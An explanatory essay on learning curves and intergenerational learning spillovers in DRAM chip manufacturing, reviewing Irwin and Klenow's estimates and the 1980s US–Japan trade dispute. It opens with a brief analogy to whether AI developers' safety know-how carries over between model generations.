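# Does experience carry over from one generation to the next? Evidence from semiconductor manufacturing and its bearing on AI safety

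## Chip generations, yields and the learning curve

Learning by doing is the fall in a product's unit cost that comes with experience of making it. Economists have measured it in aircraft, chemicals and nuclear power, and it is unusually strong in semiconductors, where a factory may throw away most of its early output but very little of its later output. Chip makers also replace their products every few years, and experience with the old product may lower the cost of the new one. Economists call this an intergenerational learning spillover, or carry-over for short, and have disputed its size since the 1980s. A similar question arises for developers of artificial intelligence, who learn through training, testing and repair how to keep one model's behaviour acceptable, then replace it with a more capable model. Each new model starts from a safer position if this know-how carries over. Otherwise,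 the developer has to relearn much of it while the consequences of failure grow.

### From wafer to working chip

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a complete electronic circuit on a small piece of silicon. Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, described how manufacturers made chips at the time. They began with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon about a millimetre thick and usually 3 to 6 inches across. They grew a layer of silicon dioxide on its surface in an oven and coated that with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. They then projected a pattern onto the resist through a photomask, a template (usually of quartz) that holds the design of one layer of the circuit, and repeated the exposure until several hundred copies covered the wafer. They developed the resist to uncover parts of the oxide, etched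 those parts away with acid, and introduced phosphorus or boron into the bare silicon to give it the right electrical properties. They repeated the whole sequence for each further layer. Finally, they added metal, usually aluminium, to connect the parts of the circuit.

Each copy of the circuit on the wafer is a die. Automatic equipment tests every die and marks the failures before a saw separates the dies. The good ones then go on to packaging and a final test. The scale has changed enormously since 1987, but *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order of patterning, wafer testing and cutting.

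Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. It starts low because the tolerances are tight. In the 1980s manufacturers had to align layers to millionths of an inch and hold contamination to parts per million, and a speck of dust or an operator's cosmetics could ruin a die. Webre put the failure rate for new devices at up to 85 or 90 percent. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), the study at the centre of the carry-over debate, likewise reports that up to 90 percent of early output can be faulty, and that with experience the figure can fall below 10 percent.

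A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its dies work, so the cost per good chip falls as yield rises. If a hypothetical wafer costs $1,000 to process and holds 200 dies, a yield of 10 percent gives 20 good chips at $50 each, and a yield of 90 percent gives 180 at about $5.56 each. Most of the saving comes early. Going from 10 to 20 percent halves the cost to $25, while going from 80 to 90 percent reduces it by only 69 cents.

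Actual chip costs were also sensitive to yield. Webre gives the cost of a 64K memory chip in 1983 as $2.14 when 35 percent of the dies passed the wafer test, $1.93 at 40 percent and $1.78 at 45 percent. The ten-point increase in yield cut the cost by 36 cents a chip, a large saving in a market where buyers cared mostly about price. Irwin and Klenow cite an OECD estimate that yield factors accounted for about 80 percent of the cost of making a 64K chip in 1982.

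Yields rise because engineers use the results of one production run to adjust the next. Irwin and Klenow add in a footnote that volume alone may not be enough, since managers may also have to monitor the process and act on what they see. It is hard to establish how fast yields rose at particular firms because firms keep the figures confidential. The economists William Finan and Chris Amundsen, whom Irwin and Klenow cite, fitted a model to market data and inferred that US and Japanese makers of the 16K memory chip both began in 1978 with yields of about 2 percent. They estimated that by 1982 yields had reached 39 percent in Japan and 26 percent in the US. These are model estimates, and the US Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' lobby, held that Japanese costs fell no faster with experience than American ones.

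### The learning curve

Economists usually summarise all this in one equation:

cost = constant × experience^β

Cost here means the cost of making one more good chip. In the simplest version, experience is cumulative output (the number of chips produced so far). The exponent β is negative, so cost falls as experience grows. Each doubling of experience multiplies cost by 2^β. The learning rate is the resulting percentage fall in cost, 1 − 2^β. If β is −0.32, 2^β is about 0.80 and the learning rate is about 20 percent.

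On this curve, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. At a 20 percent learning rate, a firm whose chip costs $50 after 10,000 units will make it for $40 after 20,000 and $32 after 40,000. Lowering the cost by another $6.40 takes 40,000 more units. The fall from $50 to $5.56 on the invented wafer takes about ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative output. A firm that could start a new chip even a few doublings along the curve would have a real advantage over one that started at the beginning.

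The curve is an approximation, and it lets cost fall without limit, but yield cannot rise above 100 percent. Even at perfect yield, each chip from the invented wafer costs $5, so any further fall must come from something else, such as larger wafers. Within the range that firms actually cover, the curve usually fits well. Industry sources long quoted a learning rate of 28 percent, Irwin and Klenow found an average of 20 percent for memory chips, and Goldberg and colleagues get about 22 percent from more recent data on foundries, the factories that make chips designed by other companies.

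### Memory generations

Much of the evidence on carry-over comes from dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, explains that DRAM stands out because one firm's product is almost perfectly interchangeable with another's and because it comes in clearly marked generations, whereas most other chips improve in small steps. Each generation is named for its capacity. The 4K chip, which stores 4,096 bits, appeared in 1973, and each later generation held four times as much as the one before. The 16K, 64K, 256K and 1M chips followed at three-year intervals, with the 1M chip appearing in 1985. The 4M chip came out in 1989 and the 16M chip in 1991.

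Irwin and Klenow put the product cycle at three to five years, but the cycles overlap. Webre reports that in 1987 manufacturers were still making 16K chips, then eleven years old, as well as 64K, 256K and 1M chips. The turning point for sales comes when memory costs the same per bit on the new chip as on the old. The 16K chip reached that point against the 4K chip in 1978, and Irwin notes that a firm unprepared for such a transition could lose its sales within months. The overlap also matters for carry-over, because a firm often keeps gaining experience with the old chip while it learns to make the new one.

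Each new generation of chips has smaller features, which leave less room for error in manufacturing. Webre warned that methods suited to larger features could stop working or even become counterproductive, so that engineers had to rethink virtually every machine and step. For example, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, in *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances*, the lines on the 256K chip narrowed to two microns (thousandths of a millimetre) while the chip itself grew, and makers found it so hard to keep yields economic that they developed a way to repair defects.

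A firm making that 256K chip learns from the 256K chips it has already made, which is learning within a generation. It may also learn from the 256K chips its rivals have made, because engineers change employers or firms share designs. Economists call this a cross-firm spillover. Japan's state-owned telephone company, for instance, passed designs and production technology for 64K and 256K chips to several Japanese manufacturers. The firm may also draw on its years of making the 64K chip, which is carry-over. All three would lower the cost of a 256K chip, and a price chart does not show which of them did so, but they have quite different consequences for which firms win the next generation.

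### The "technology driver" dispute

In the 1980s American officials and chip makers commonly called DRAMs "technology drivers". In the fullest statement that Irwin and Klenow quote, a federal interagency working group wrote in 1987 that learning on such a chip could give another chip "better starting yields, faster yield improvement, and often improved final yields". These are three separate claims, and the invented wafer shows how they differ.

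Suppose that without any carry-over a new chip would start at a yield of 10 percent and settle at 90 percent after two years.

- With a better start, it might open at 20 percent, and the first good chips would cost $25 instead of $50.
- With faster improvement, it would still open at 10 percent and settle at 90, but might get there in one year. The saving falls entirely in between.
- With a better end point, it might settle at 95 percent. That takes only about 30 cents off each chip, but off every chip the factory makes from then on.

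A firm could have any one of these advantages without the others. In the learning-curve equation, a better start is like having some experience in advance, and faster improvement is a steeper β. The equation has no end point, so it cannot represent a better one. An economist who simply adds output of the old chip to output of the new one is testing mainly for a better start, which matters less in relative terms as the firm makes more of the new chip.

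The Semiconductor Industry Association claimed in 1983 that DRAMs let firms cut costs in virtually all their other product lines. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, took the same view in *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987). It described DRAMs as the hardest chips to manufacture competitively and argued that microprocessors and other types of memory drew on DRAM technology. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cited the large volume of DRAM sales, the highest of any chip, and the speed at which DRAM makers increased feature density, which was faster than for other chips. On this account, DRAM makers met each manufacturing problem first.

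Yui Kimura disagreed in a 1988 book on the Japanese industry, which Irwin and Klenow quote. He argued that learning tended to be specific to a product because fabrication processes differ between devices. The photomasks differ too, and substantial gains in yield often come from improving the masks. A firm that has spent a year removing flaws from the masks for its 64K chip cannot use them to print a 256K chip.

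Webre's description of the factories partly supports both the working group and Kimura. Manufacturers commonly used the same production lines for memories and microprocessors, though not at the same time, which suggests that much of what they knew about running a line applied to both. His warning about smaller features supports Kimura. Neither point establishes how much the surviving knowledge was worth in dollars per chip, and the working group wrote only that transfer "can" bring these benefits. Irwin and Klenow's later estimates were closer to Kimura's position.

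### Why it mattered for trade with Japan

The argument was urgent because American firms were losing the DRAM market. *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm 1993) reports that three Japanese companies, Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC, had taken 40 percent of US sales of 16K chips by the end of 1979. Irwin reports that the US share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 percent to a peak of 75 percent.

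Suppose a government helps its firms win the 64K generation. If their experience carries over, they begin the 256K generation with lower costs, sell more, learn more, and enter the 1M generation even further ahead. A temporary subsidy would then have bought a lasting lead, and a rival government would have reason to respond early. With little carry-over, the lead lasts about as long as the product, three to five years, and competitors then have a new chance to win. A lasting lead also requires the knowledge to stay inside the firm, as Irwin and Klenow note in a footnote. If it leaks, competitors start the next generation with an advantage too. The economists Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman had suggested that the basic innovations between memory generations were hard for a firm to keep to itself.

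The Defense Science Board had a separate worry, to which Kimura's objection does not apply. It expected the suppliers of chip-making equipment and materials to follow DRAM production abroad, which would leave the remaining American chip makers reliant on foreign machinery.

The US government acted before anyone had measured the effect. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop its firms from "dumping" chips (selling them abroad below cost or some official measure of fair value) and to help foreign producers reach 20 percent of the Japanese market. In March 1987 President Reagan announced tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million of Japanese imports, saying that Japan had broken the agreement. Congress was meanwhile considering giving about $600 million over six years to Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers that was meant to improve manufacturing methods in general. Webre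 records that the first official price floors made DRAM prices in the United States quadruple overnight.

Learning by doing also complicated the charge of dumping. Flamm simulated the life of the 1M chip and found that prices would drop below common measures of average cost for part of that time even if no firm was trying to drive out its rivals. In 1993 he still saw little compelling evidence on technological spillovers, even on basic questions such as whether they crossed between industries or stayed within one region. Manufacturers did not publish their costs or yields, so an economist who wanted to test the technology-driver claim had to start from observable prices and shipments.

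## How costs are inferred from prices and sales

Market analysts tracked memory chip prices closely, so economists usually estimated learning curves using price in place of cost. They fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of a chip's average price in each year or quarter to the logarithm of the industry's cumulative output. The slope of the line is an estimate of β, the exponent in the learning-curve equation, which converts directly into a learning rate. Irwin and Klenow report that in such studies cumulative output alone typically accounts for about 98 percent of the variation in price. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost anything that falls steadily over a product's life will correlate closely with something that rises steadily.

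### The origin of the 28 percent figure

The industry's most commonly quoted learning rate, 28 percent, came from the simplest version of this method. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, gave the figure in *Electronics Technology* (1983), citing a *Business Week* article of 1974 and a Commerce Department report of 1979. Irwin and Klenow traced the department's calculation to data in a Morgan Stanley newsletter of 1976. The department had taken yearly totals for all integrated circuits from 1964 to 1975 and found that the average price, adjusted for inflation, fell by 28 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, but none of these sources had measured costs.

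The figure also averages over very different products from the industry's early years. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in a footnote that a given chip could differ from it substantially. Irwin and Klenow add that the data probably covered only US production. If foreign output was growing faster, the true number of doublings was larger and the fall in price per doubling was smaller.

According to Irwin and Klenow, Baldwin and Krugman (1986) nonetheless took the 28 percent rate as given when they simulated competition between American and Japanese makers of the 16K chip in *Market Access and International Competition*. From the simulation, they concluded that a protected home market had been crucial to the Japanese firms.

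Other price regressions gave quite different learning rates. Douglas Webbink, in a 1977 study for the Federal Trade Commission, estimated 24 percent from nine yearly observations on digital circuits. Andrew Dick got 19 percent for the 1K memory chip from seven observations and 7 percent for the 4K from six. Harald Gruber found no significant learning in DRAMs once he allowed for current output and the passage of time. Irwin and Klenow ran the same kind of regression as Dick on 47 quarters of data for the 4K chip and got 20 percent.

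### Why price is a poor stand-in for cost

The main weakness of the method is that the gap between price and cost changes over a chip's life, and more data cannot fix this. Pozdena, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found in 1987 that one or two firms typically introduced each new DRAM and that others then entered gradually. Irwin and Klenow put the eventual number of competitors at up to 20. As competitors enter, each seller becomes less able to charge more than cost, so the price falls even if no firm has learned to make the chip at lower cost.

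Growing competition can make a price regression greatly overstate learning. Suppose a chip always costs $10 to make, and a 1 percent cut in its price raises sales by 1.8 percent. A profit-maximising monopolist would charge $22.50, while ten competing firms of equal size would charge about $10.59. If cumulative output doubled three times as the market moved from one seller to ten, a price regression would give a learning rate of about 22 percent, even though the cost never fell. If it doubled ten times, the spurious rate would be about 7 percent.

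Inferring costs from prices can also lead to the opposite error, understating learning. Chip makers often set early prices below their initial production costs to win market share, a tactic the Office of Technology Assessment called forward pricing. Because prices start below cost, they later fall less than costs do. The two errors do not necessarily cancel out.

Pozdena tried to account for competition by adding the combined market share of the three largest firms to his regression, along with time and current output. He still found that prices fell as cumulative output rose. But he used industry averages, which he acknowledged are a poor guide to the experience of individual firms. He also doubted that company accounts would settle the matter, since it is hard to separate the cost of one product from a conglomerate's other spending.

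One economist, William Nye, did have cost estimates, which the Commerce Department had constructed for six Japanese firms during dumping cases. He found that firms with more cumulative output had lower costs. The estimates covered only one point in time, so he could not tell whether experience had lowered those firms' costs or whether their costs had been lower all along.

### From price to marginal cost

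Irwin and Klenow instead used economic theory to estimate the gap between price and cost for each firm in each quarter. Their data, from the consulting firm Dataquest, cover 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, from the 4K to the 16M, between 1974 and 1992. The data include the average selling price of each chip and the number that each firm shipped. A separate 5-volt version of the 16K chip brought the number of products to eight. On average, 18 firms made each chip.

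Shipments are a reasonable substitute for production here because chip prices fell so fast that holding stock was expensive. The National Academies likewise describe chip inventories as quick to lose value. But sales data miss the very beginning of the learning curve. *Electronics Technology* gives the rule of thumb that firms seldom marketed a chip beyond samples until about 10 percent of the dies worked, which could take a year on the production line. A rise in yield from 1 to 10 percent cuts the cost of a good chip by nine tenths. If experience with an older chip, or anything else, helps a firm during that period, the benefit may appear in sales data only as an earlier launch.

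The model assumes competition in quantities, which economists call Cournot competition. Each firm decides how many chips to make, taking its rivals' output as given, and all of them sell at the same market price. This suits DRAMs fairly well because buyers can easily switch between suppliers. If a firm makes one more chip, it earns the price of that chip but slightly depresses the price of all its others, and this loss is greater for a firm with a larger share of the market. A firm that maximises profit expands until the net gain from one more chip equals the cost of making it:

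price × (1 − market share / size of the demand elasticity) = marginal cost

The demand elasticity is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. Irwin and Klenow chose a value of −1.8 instead of estimating it. Earlier studies had found values between about −1.5 and −2.3.

If a chip sells for $10, a firm with 20 percent of the market has a marginal cost of $10 × (1 − 0.2/1.8), or $8.89, and a markup of $1.11. By the same calculation, a rival with 5 percent of the market has a marginal cost of $9.72.

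Since every firm faces the same price, any difference between two firms' inferred costs comes entirely from market share. These costs also fall within a narrow range, as even a firm with 30 percent of the market has an inferred cost only 17 percent below the price. A firm that sells a lot for some reason other than low cost, such as loyal customers, will look more efficient than it is. Irwin and Klenow gave each firm its own constant in the cost equation, which accounts for advantages that last for the whole life of the chip but not for temporary ones.

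### Counting future savings

Marginal cost in this equation has to include the value of learning. A chip made today adds to the firm's experience and so lowers the cost of every chip the firm makes afterwards. The firm should be willing to produce it at a loss if the later savings are large enough. Irwin and Klenow therefore work with what they call dynamic marginal cost:

dynamic marginal cost = current marginal cost − expected future savings from today's output

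If making one more chip would save the firm with 20 percent of the market $3 in future costs, measured in today's money, then the chip costs $11.89 to make now, which is that $3 plus the firm's dynamic marginal cost of $8.89. The firm sells the chip for $10. Sales below current cost like this one complicated the charge of dumping.

Nobody outside the firm can observe the savings it expects, so Irwin and Klenow compared each quarter with the next. A chip made in either quarter adds equally to experience in all later quarters, so most of the expected savings cancel out, leaving a relationship between prices, market shares and experience in adjacent quarters. The firm's expectations about the next quarter are still unobservable, so Irwin and Klenow also used variables that shift output but are not part of the firm's costs, such as computer production in the United States and Japan.

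Current marginal cost, adjusted for general inflation, then follows the usual learning curve. It equals a constant specific to the firm multiplied by experience^β, with an allowance for technical progress from outside the firm.

### Whose output counts as experience

The older regressions counted every chip in the world as equal experience for every firm. Irwin and Klenow let the data decide, with an experience stock that has three parts:

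experience = own output + α × output of other domestic firms + γ × output of foreign firms

All the outputs are cumulative. The weights α and γ measure how much a firm learns from a chip made by another domestic firm (α) or a foreign firm (γ), relative to one of its own. If both are zero, firms learn only from their own output. If α is 1 and γ is 0, firms in each country share a pool of knowledge that foreign firms cannot use. If both are 1, every firm learns equally from the whole industry's output, which was the assumption behind the older regressions. Irwin and Klenow later add the previous generation's output to the same stock to test for carry-over.

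For example, suppose a firm has made 10 million chips, other firms in its country have made 30 million and foreign firms have made 40 million. With α at 0.28 and γ at 0.32, the firm's experience stock is 10 + 8.4 + 12.8, or 31.2 million. Its cost falls by the full learning rate only when this total doubles. If the firm raised its own total to 20 million while the others made no more chips, the stock would rise by 32 percent.

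### What they found

The estimated learning rates ranged from 10 percent for the 16M chip to 27 percent for the 16K, and averaged 20 percent. The simple price regressions also averaged about 20 percent, but the match is partly luck because they have two opposing biases. They count falling markups as learning, which raises the estimated rate, and they assume a firm learns as much from other firms' output as from its own, which lowers it.

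The method produced very imprecise estimates of the two weights. For the 256K chip, the estimate of α was 2.27 with a standard error of 3.17, which is compatible with almost any view of how knowledge spreads. Irwin and Klenow therefore tried a simpler version, in which dynamic marginal cost follows the learning curve directly. The learning rates again averaged 20 percent, and the estimates of the weights were much more precise, averaging 0.28 for domestic firms and 0.32 for foreign ones. A firm thus learns more than three times as much from making a chip itself as from a chip made by another firm, and the other firm's nationality makes little difference.

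The simpler version can bias the estimates, as Irwin and Klenow explain in a footnote. Dynamic marginal cost falls more slowly than current marginal cost because the savings still to come shrink as the product nears the end of its life. If it is current cost that follows the learning curve, the simpler version understates the learning rate and overstates the weights on other firms' output. A firm's own output might then count for rather more than three times as much as a rival's.

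With these weights, for all eight chips, Irwin and Klenow could reject both the idea that firms learn only from themselves and the idea of closed national pools. They could reject a single world pool for six of the eight. The estimates do not show whether knowledge leaks out or firms trade it deliberately. Irwin and Klenow collected data on joint ventures to see whether partners learned more from each other, but the results were too imprecise to tell.

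In *Sematech*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) later summarised the finding by saying that most production knowledge remains inside the firm. This is true of the knowledge gained from an additional chip, and so of a firm's incentive to produce it, but not of a firm's total experience. The rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so a typical firm drew most of its experience stock from others. For the firm in the example, less than a third of that stock came from its own production. A government that subsidised a domestic chip maker would therefore be paying partly for foreign firms to learn.

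Japanese firms did not have a steeper learning curve. For seven of the eight chips, Irwin and Klenow could not distinguish their learning rate from everyone else's. On the 1M chip, the rates were 17.7 and 16.7 percent, a gap too small to explain Japan's rise. Japanese firms also did not start from lower costs. This is hard to reconcile with Finan and Amundsen's estimate that Japanese yields on the 16K chip had pulled well ahead by 1982, although both results depend on models. Pozdena also found no significant difference between American and Japanese production lines in the area of silicon they processed with given labour and equipment, but he counted wafers rather than working chips, so he could not have detected a difference in yield.

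### How much depends on the assumptions

The learning rate hardly depends on the elasticity that Irwin and Klenow assumed. It averages 19.6 percent with an elasticity of −1.4 instead of −1.8, and 20.1 percent with −2.2. The weights on other firms are much more sensitive. With −1.4, they fall to 0.19 for domestic firms and 0.23 for foreign ones, and with −2.2 they rise to 0.35 and 0.40. A firm may therefore learn from two and a half to about five times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and the estimate of three times is in the middle of this wide range.

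The markup equation also requires that firms could have made more chips. When factories are full, scarcity raises the price, and the cost inferred from the equation is too high. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that chip makers used between 43 and 78 percent of their wafer capacity from 1978 to 1992, but these figures cover all semiconductors, and DRAM lines may have been busier. Kenneth Flamm was confident that capacity had held back DRAM makers only from mid-1988 to mid-1989. That was a formative period for the 1M chip, which was then about three years old.

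Missing data on research spending are harder to dismiss. Each firm's constant accounts for research it did before it began production, but Irwin and Klenow had no figures for later research. If a firm spends steadily on better equipment and processes while it produces, the estimated effect of experience includes the resulting savings. *Electronics Technology* lists better equipment and changes to the chip's design among the reasons that costs fall along the curve, which suggests that a learning rate measures more than what people learn from repetition.

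The data also leave out firms that made DRAMs only for their own use, notably IBM. IBM was a serious producer, and its engineers described regular exchanges about yields on the 64K chip between its plants in Vermont and Germany. Its absence should have little effect on the estimated learning rates if its output grew roughly in line with everyone else's. But if other firms learned from IBM, the estimates would attribute those lessons to the firms in the sample and overstate the learning from each chip they made.

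The inferred "cost" can reflect more than the cost of making chips, as a check on the 1986 trade agreement shows. Irwin and Klenow tested whether Japanese firms' costs changed from the third quarter of 1987, after the United States had imposed its tariffs. For 64K and 256K chips, they found an effect equivalent to an increase of about 25 percent in Japanese costs. The Japanese government had pressed firms to produce less, which is a far more plausible explanation than a sudden loss of efficiency in their factories. The method cannot distinguish a firm that is restricting output from one whose costs have risen.

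### Learning or the passage of time

Costs might also fall over time regardless of how many chips a particular firm has made, because equipment suppliers improve their machines and chemists improve photoresists. Irwin and Klenow tested for this by adding a time trend to the simpler version of their model. The table gives each chip's learning rate, in percent, with and without the trend, and the number of quarters of price data for that chip.

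| Chip | Quarters of data | Simple price regression | Model without time trend | Model with time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 47 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| 16K | 37 | 24.0 | 28.7 | 20.1 |
| 16K (5-volt) | 26 | 18.3 | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| 64K | 55 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| 256K | 40 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 21.3 |
| 1M | 29 | 16.5 | 18.4 | 1.3 |
| 4M | 17 | 20.2 | 18.7 | 31.5 |
| 16M | 6 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |

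The average learning rate falls only from 20 to 18 percent, and Irwin and Klenow considered their conclusions broadly intact. But the estimates for the later generations change much more. The learning rate for the 1M chip falls almost to zero and is statistically indistinguishable from it. The estimated weights on other firms' output also drop to zero. Nearly all of the fall in cost now comes from the trend, at about 9 percent a quarter.

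For the 4M chip, the estimated learning rate jumps to 31.5 percent, but only because the regression also estimates that the chip's cost would have risen by about 17 percent every quarter without learning. It is hard to think of anything in the industry that could have caused such a rise. Cumulative output and time probably rose so closely together over the 17 quarters that the regression could not separate their effects, and a large error in one estimate offset a large error in the other. The 1M chip had a longer record, but its early years included both the trade agreement and the 1988–89 shortage, which moved prices for reasons unrelated to learning or technical progress.

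Adding a time trend changes the estimated learning rates for the three chips with at least ten years of data, the 4K, 64K and 256K, by less than two percentage points, and the rates stay between 19 and 23 percent. For these chips there is good evidence that costs fell by about a fifth with each doubling of experience. The estimates for the 1M, 4M and 16M chips are too unstable to show how fast firms learned to make any one of them.

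## Irwin and Klenow's test of carry-over between memory chips

Irwin and Klenow tested for carry-over by adding the previous generation's output to each firm's experience stock. With the terms written out, their equation (7) is:

experience = [own output + w × others' output] + ρ × [own previous-generation output + w × others' previous-generation output]

All four outputs are cumulative, and w is the weight on other firms' chips. The carry-over coefficient ρ measures how much a unit of experience with the old chip is worth in units of experience with the new one. If ρ is 1, making a 64K chip teaches a firm as much about making 256K chips as making a 256K chip does. If ρ is 0.1, the firm has to make ten old chips to learn as much as it would from making one new chip, and if ρ is 0, output of the old chip adds nothing to the stock of experience.

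Among other simplifications, the equation counts only experience from the immediately preceding generation, so output of 4K chips can lower the cost of 16K chips but not of 64K chips. Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, later found no significant learning from two generations back, which supports this restriction. However, he found substantial carry-over to the 256K chip, where Irwin and Klenow found none.

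The single weight w also replaces the separate weights on domestic and foreign firms, which makes the estimates more precise. Irwin and Klenow justify this by saying that their earlier tests did not reject equal weights. This slightly overstates their results, since the tests did reject equal weights for two of the eight chips, including the 1M. Otherwise, the test follows the simpler version of their cost model.

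### The seven estimates

The data include no predecessor for the 4K chip, which leaves seven cases. The table gives ρ for each, with its standard error. It also gives β, the exponent of the learning curve, before and after Irwin and Klenow added the previous generation.

| New chip | Previous chip | ρ | Standard error of ρ | β without carry-over | β with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 4K | 0.362 | 0.098 | −0.488 | −0.848 |
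| 16K (5-volt) | 16K | −0.0006 | 0.0002 | −0.217 | −0.206 |
| 64K | 16K | 0.313 | 0.195 | −0.375 | −0.395 |
| 256K | 64K | 0.000 | 0.0001 | −0.314 | −0.314 |
| 1M | 256K | 0.128 | 0.061 | −0.293 | −0.619 |
| 4M | 1M | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.299 | −0.293 |
| 16M | 4M | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.251 | −0.303 |

Irwin and Klenow describe five of these estimates as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely put them so far from zero relative to their standard errors. They consider only two of the five, for the 16K and the 1M, economically significant. For the other three, the five-volt 16K, the 4M and the 16M, ρ is tiny but its standard error is even smaller. A coefficient that rounds to 0.000 is below 0.0005, so 100 million units of old experience would count as fewer than 50,000 units of new experience. Irwin and Klenow multiplied each of these three coefficients by the previous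 generation's entire output and found that the contribution was still trivial. The five-volt estimate is also negative. Taken literally, it would mean that experience with the original 16K chip very slightly raised costs.

The estimate for the 64K chip, 0.313, is nearly as large as the one for the 16K, but it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from about −0.08 to 0.70, so the data are compatible with anything from no carry-over to almost twice as much as for the 16K. The estimate for the 256K chip is zero with a very small standard error. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but only the 256K result is evidence that carry-over was absent, at least in the form the equation allows.

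The article's abstract omits these distinctions when it calls carry-over weak and "marginally significant in only two of seven DRAM generations". "Marginally" suits the 1M estimate, which is 2.1 standard errors from zero, but not the 16K estimate, which is 3.7. Two of the seven estimates are substantial, four are close to zero and one could be either, but a reader of the abstract would probably conclude that carry-over was absent in all but two generations. The 16K result agrees with what people in the industry believed at the time. Irwin and Klenow note that experience with the 4K chip came up often in the late-1970s debate over Japan's entry into the market.

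### A head start that fades

An example shows what the 1M estimate implies for costs. Suppose a firm has an experience stock of 100 million units from the 256K generation, counting its own output in full and other firms' output at the weight w. With ρ at 0.128, this is worth 12.8 million units of experience with the 1M chip. The firm's cost is then lower than it would be without carry-over by the factor:

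((current experience + 12.8) / current experience)^−0.619

| Experience with the 1M chip (millions) | Total with carry-over (millions) | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 80% |
| 10 | 22.8 | 40% |
| 50 | 62.8 | 13% |
| 200 | 212.8 | 4% |

The old experience always counts as 12.8 million units, so its share of total experience and the advantage it gives both shrink as the firm makes more of the new chip. If the firm's own output grows in step with its experience stock, its total cost of production between 10 and 200 million units is still about 14 percent lower than it would be without carry-over.

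The importance of ρ therefore depends on how many of the old chips the industry has made by the time the new one appears. A ρ of 0.05 could matter much more after enormous sales of the old chip than a ρ of 0.3 after small sales. The head start is worth most in the earliest months of production, but sales data miss the part of those months before a firm has enough working chips to sell.

### How much of it belongs to the incumbent

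In the trade dispute with Japan, the question was whether a firm that beat its rivals in one generation of chips would start the next with an advantage over them. The coefficient ρ overstates that advantage because, in equation (7), a newcomer also benefits from other firms' production of the old chips.

Suppose that an incumbent made 34 million 256K chips and all other firms together made 200 million. If other firms' output is weighted by w = 0.332, the estimate for the 1M chip, the incumbent has about 100 million units of experience with the old chip. A newcomer that made none has about 78 million, because it learns from all 234 million at the same weight. Multiplied by ρ, the experience that carries over to the new chip is 12.9 million units for the incumbent and 9.9 million for the newcomer. The incumbent's lead is only 2.9 million units, which is ρ × (1 − w) times its own output of the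 old chip.

When both firms have 10 million units of experience with the 1M chip, the incumbent's cost is about 8 percent lower than the newcomer's. At 200 million units, the gap is less than 1 percent. Over the whole range, the incumbent spends about 3 percent less than the newcomer, while carry-over as a whole would save 14 percent. Most of the benefit is shared across the industry, including with firms that have never made a memory chip.

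For the 16K chip, ρ is much higher, but so is w, at 0.655. Each 4K chip that a firm had made itself gave it about as much advantage over newcomers as an eighth of a 16K chip. The corresponding figure for the 1M chip is about a twelfth.

This result depends partly on the assumption that w is the same for newcomers and established producers. A company that has never run a memory line may find it harder to use what it learns from rivals. Siebert and Zulehner (2009), in *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure*, list the capacity to absorb technology among the factors that may make some firms persistently more productive than others. If newcomers absorb less, the incumbent's advantage is larger than ρ × (1 − w). Irwin and Klenow's test could not have detected this, because it estimates a single w for each chip.

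### Firms that entered and firms that left

Irwin and Klenow also looked at which firms made each chip. If experience with the old chip were a large private advantage, firms without it should have found it hard to enter. But seven new firms entered the DRAM market successfully with the 64K chip, and five left. With the 256K chip, four entered and three left.

Siebert's list of producers shows that five of the seven firms that entered with the 64K, including Samsung, Hyundai and Micron, went on to make every generation up to the 16M. Three of the five firms that left, Intersil, Signetics and SGS-Ates, did so despite having made both the 4K and the 16K.

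The same list supports Irwin and Klenow's argument less well at the 16K generation, which they do not discuss in this context. Six firms entered and only one left, yet this generation has the highest estimate of ρ. If heavy entry at the 64K is evidence against carry-over, heavy entry at the 16K should be too. Heavy entry and a high ρ are compatible if newcomers shared in the benefit, as the equation assumes. But then entry is weak evidence about ρ. It bears only on the incumbent's private lead, and it suggests that any such lead was too small to keep others out.

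Entry also depends on factors other than experience. Siebert and Zulehner report that the cost of a plant able to process 30,000 wafers a month rose from $0.5 billion in 1985 to $2.5 billion in 1999. In their account, fast-growing demand drew firms into the early generations, and the cost of new technology later drove some of them out. A government or parent company willing to pay for a plant could bring in a newcomer even if the newcomer's costs were higher for a while.

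The survival of established firms does not prove that experience carried over either. According to Siebert's list, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Motorola, NEC and Texas Instruments made every generation from the 4K to the 64M. Siebert and Zulehner found that the order in which firms entered a generation was a poor predictor of which ones survived. Lasting differences in productivity were a better predictor, and these may come from management, organisation or alliances with other firms. Their study is a draft, and because it infers productivity from output, it does not show how much of a firm's productivity came from making earlier chips.

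### What Irwin and Klenow concluded

Irwin and Klenow argued that weak carry-over undercut the fear that Japanese industrial policy had permanently shifted the industry's location. Because product cycles were so short and little experience carried over, they expected any gain from promoting a country's chip makers to be very short-lived.

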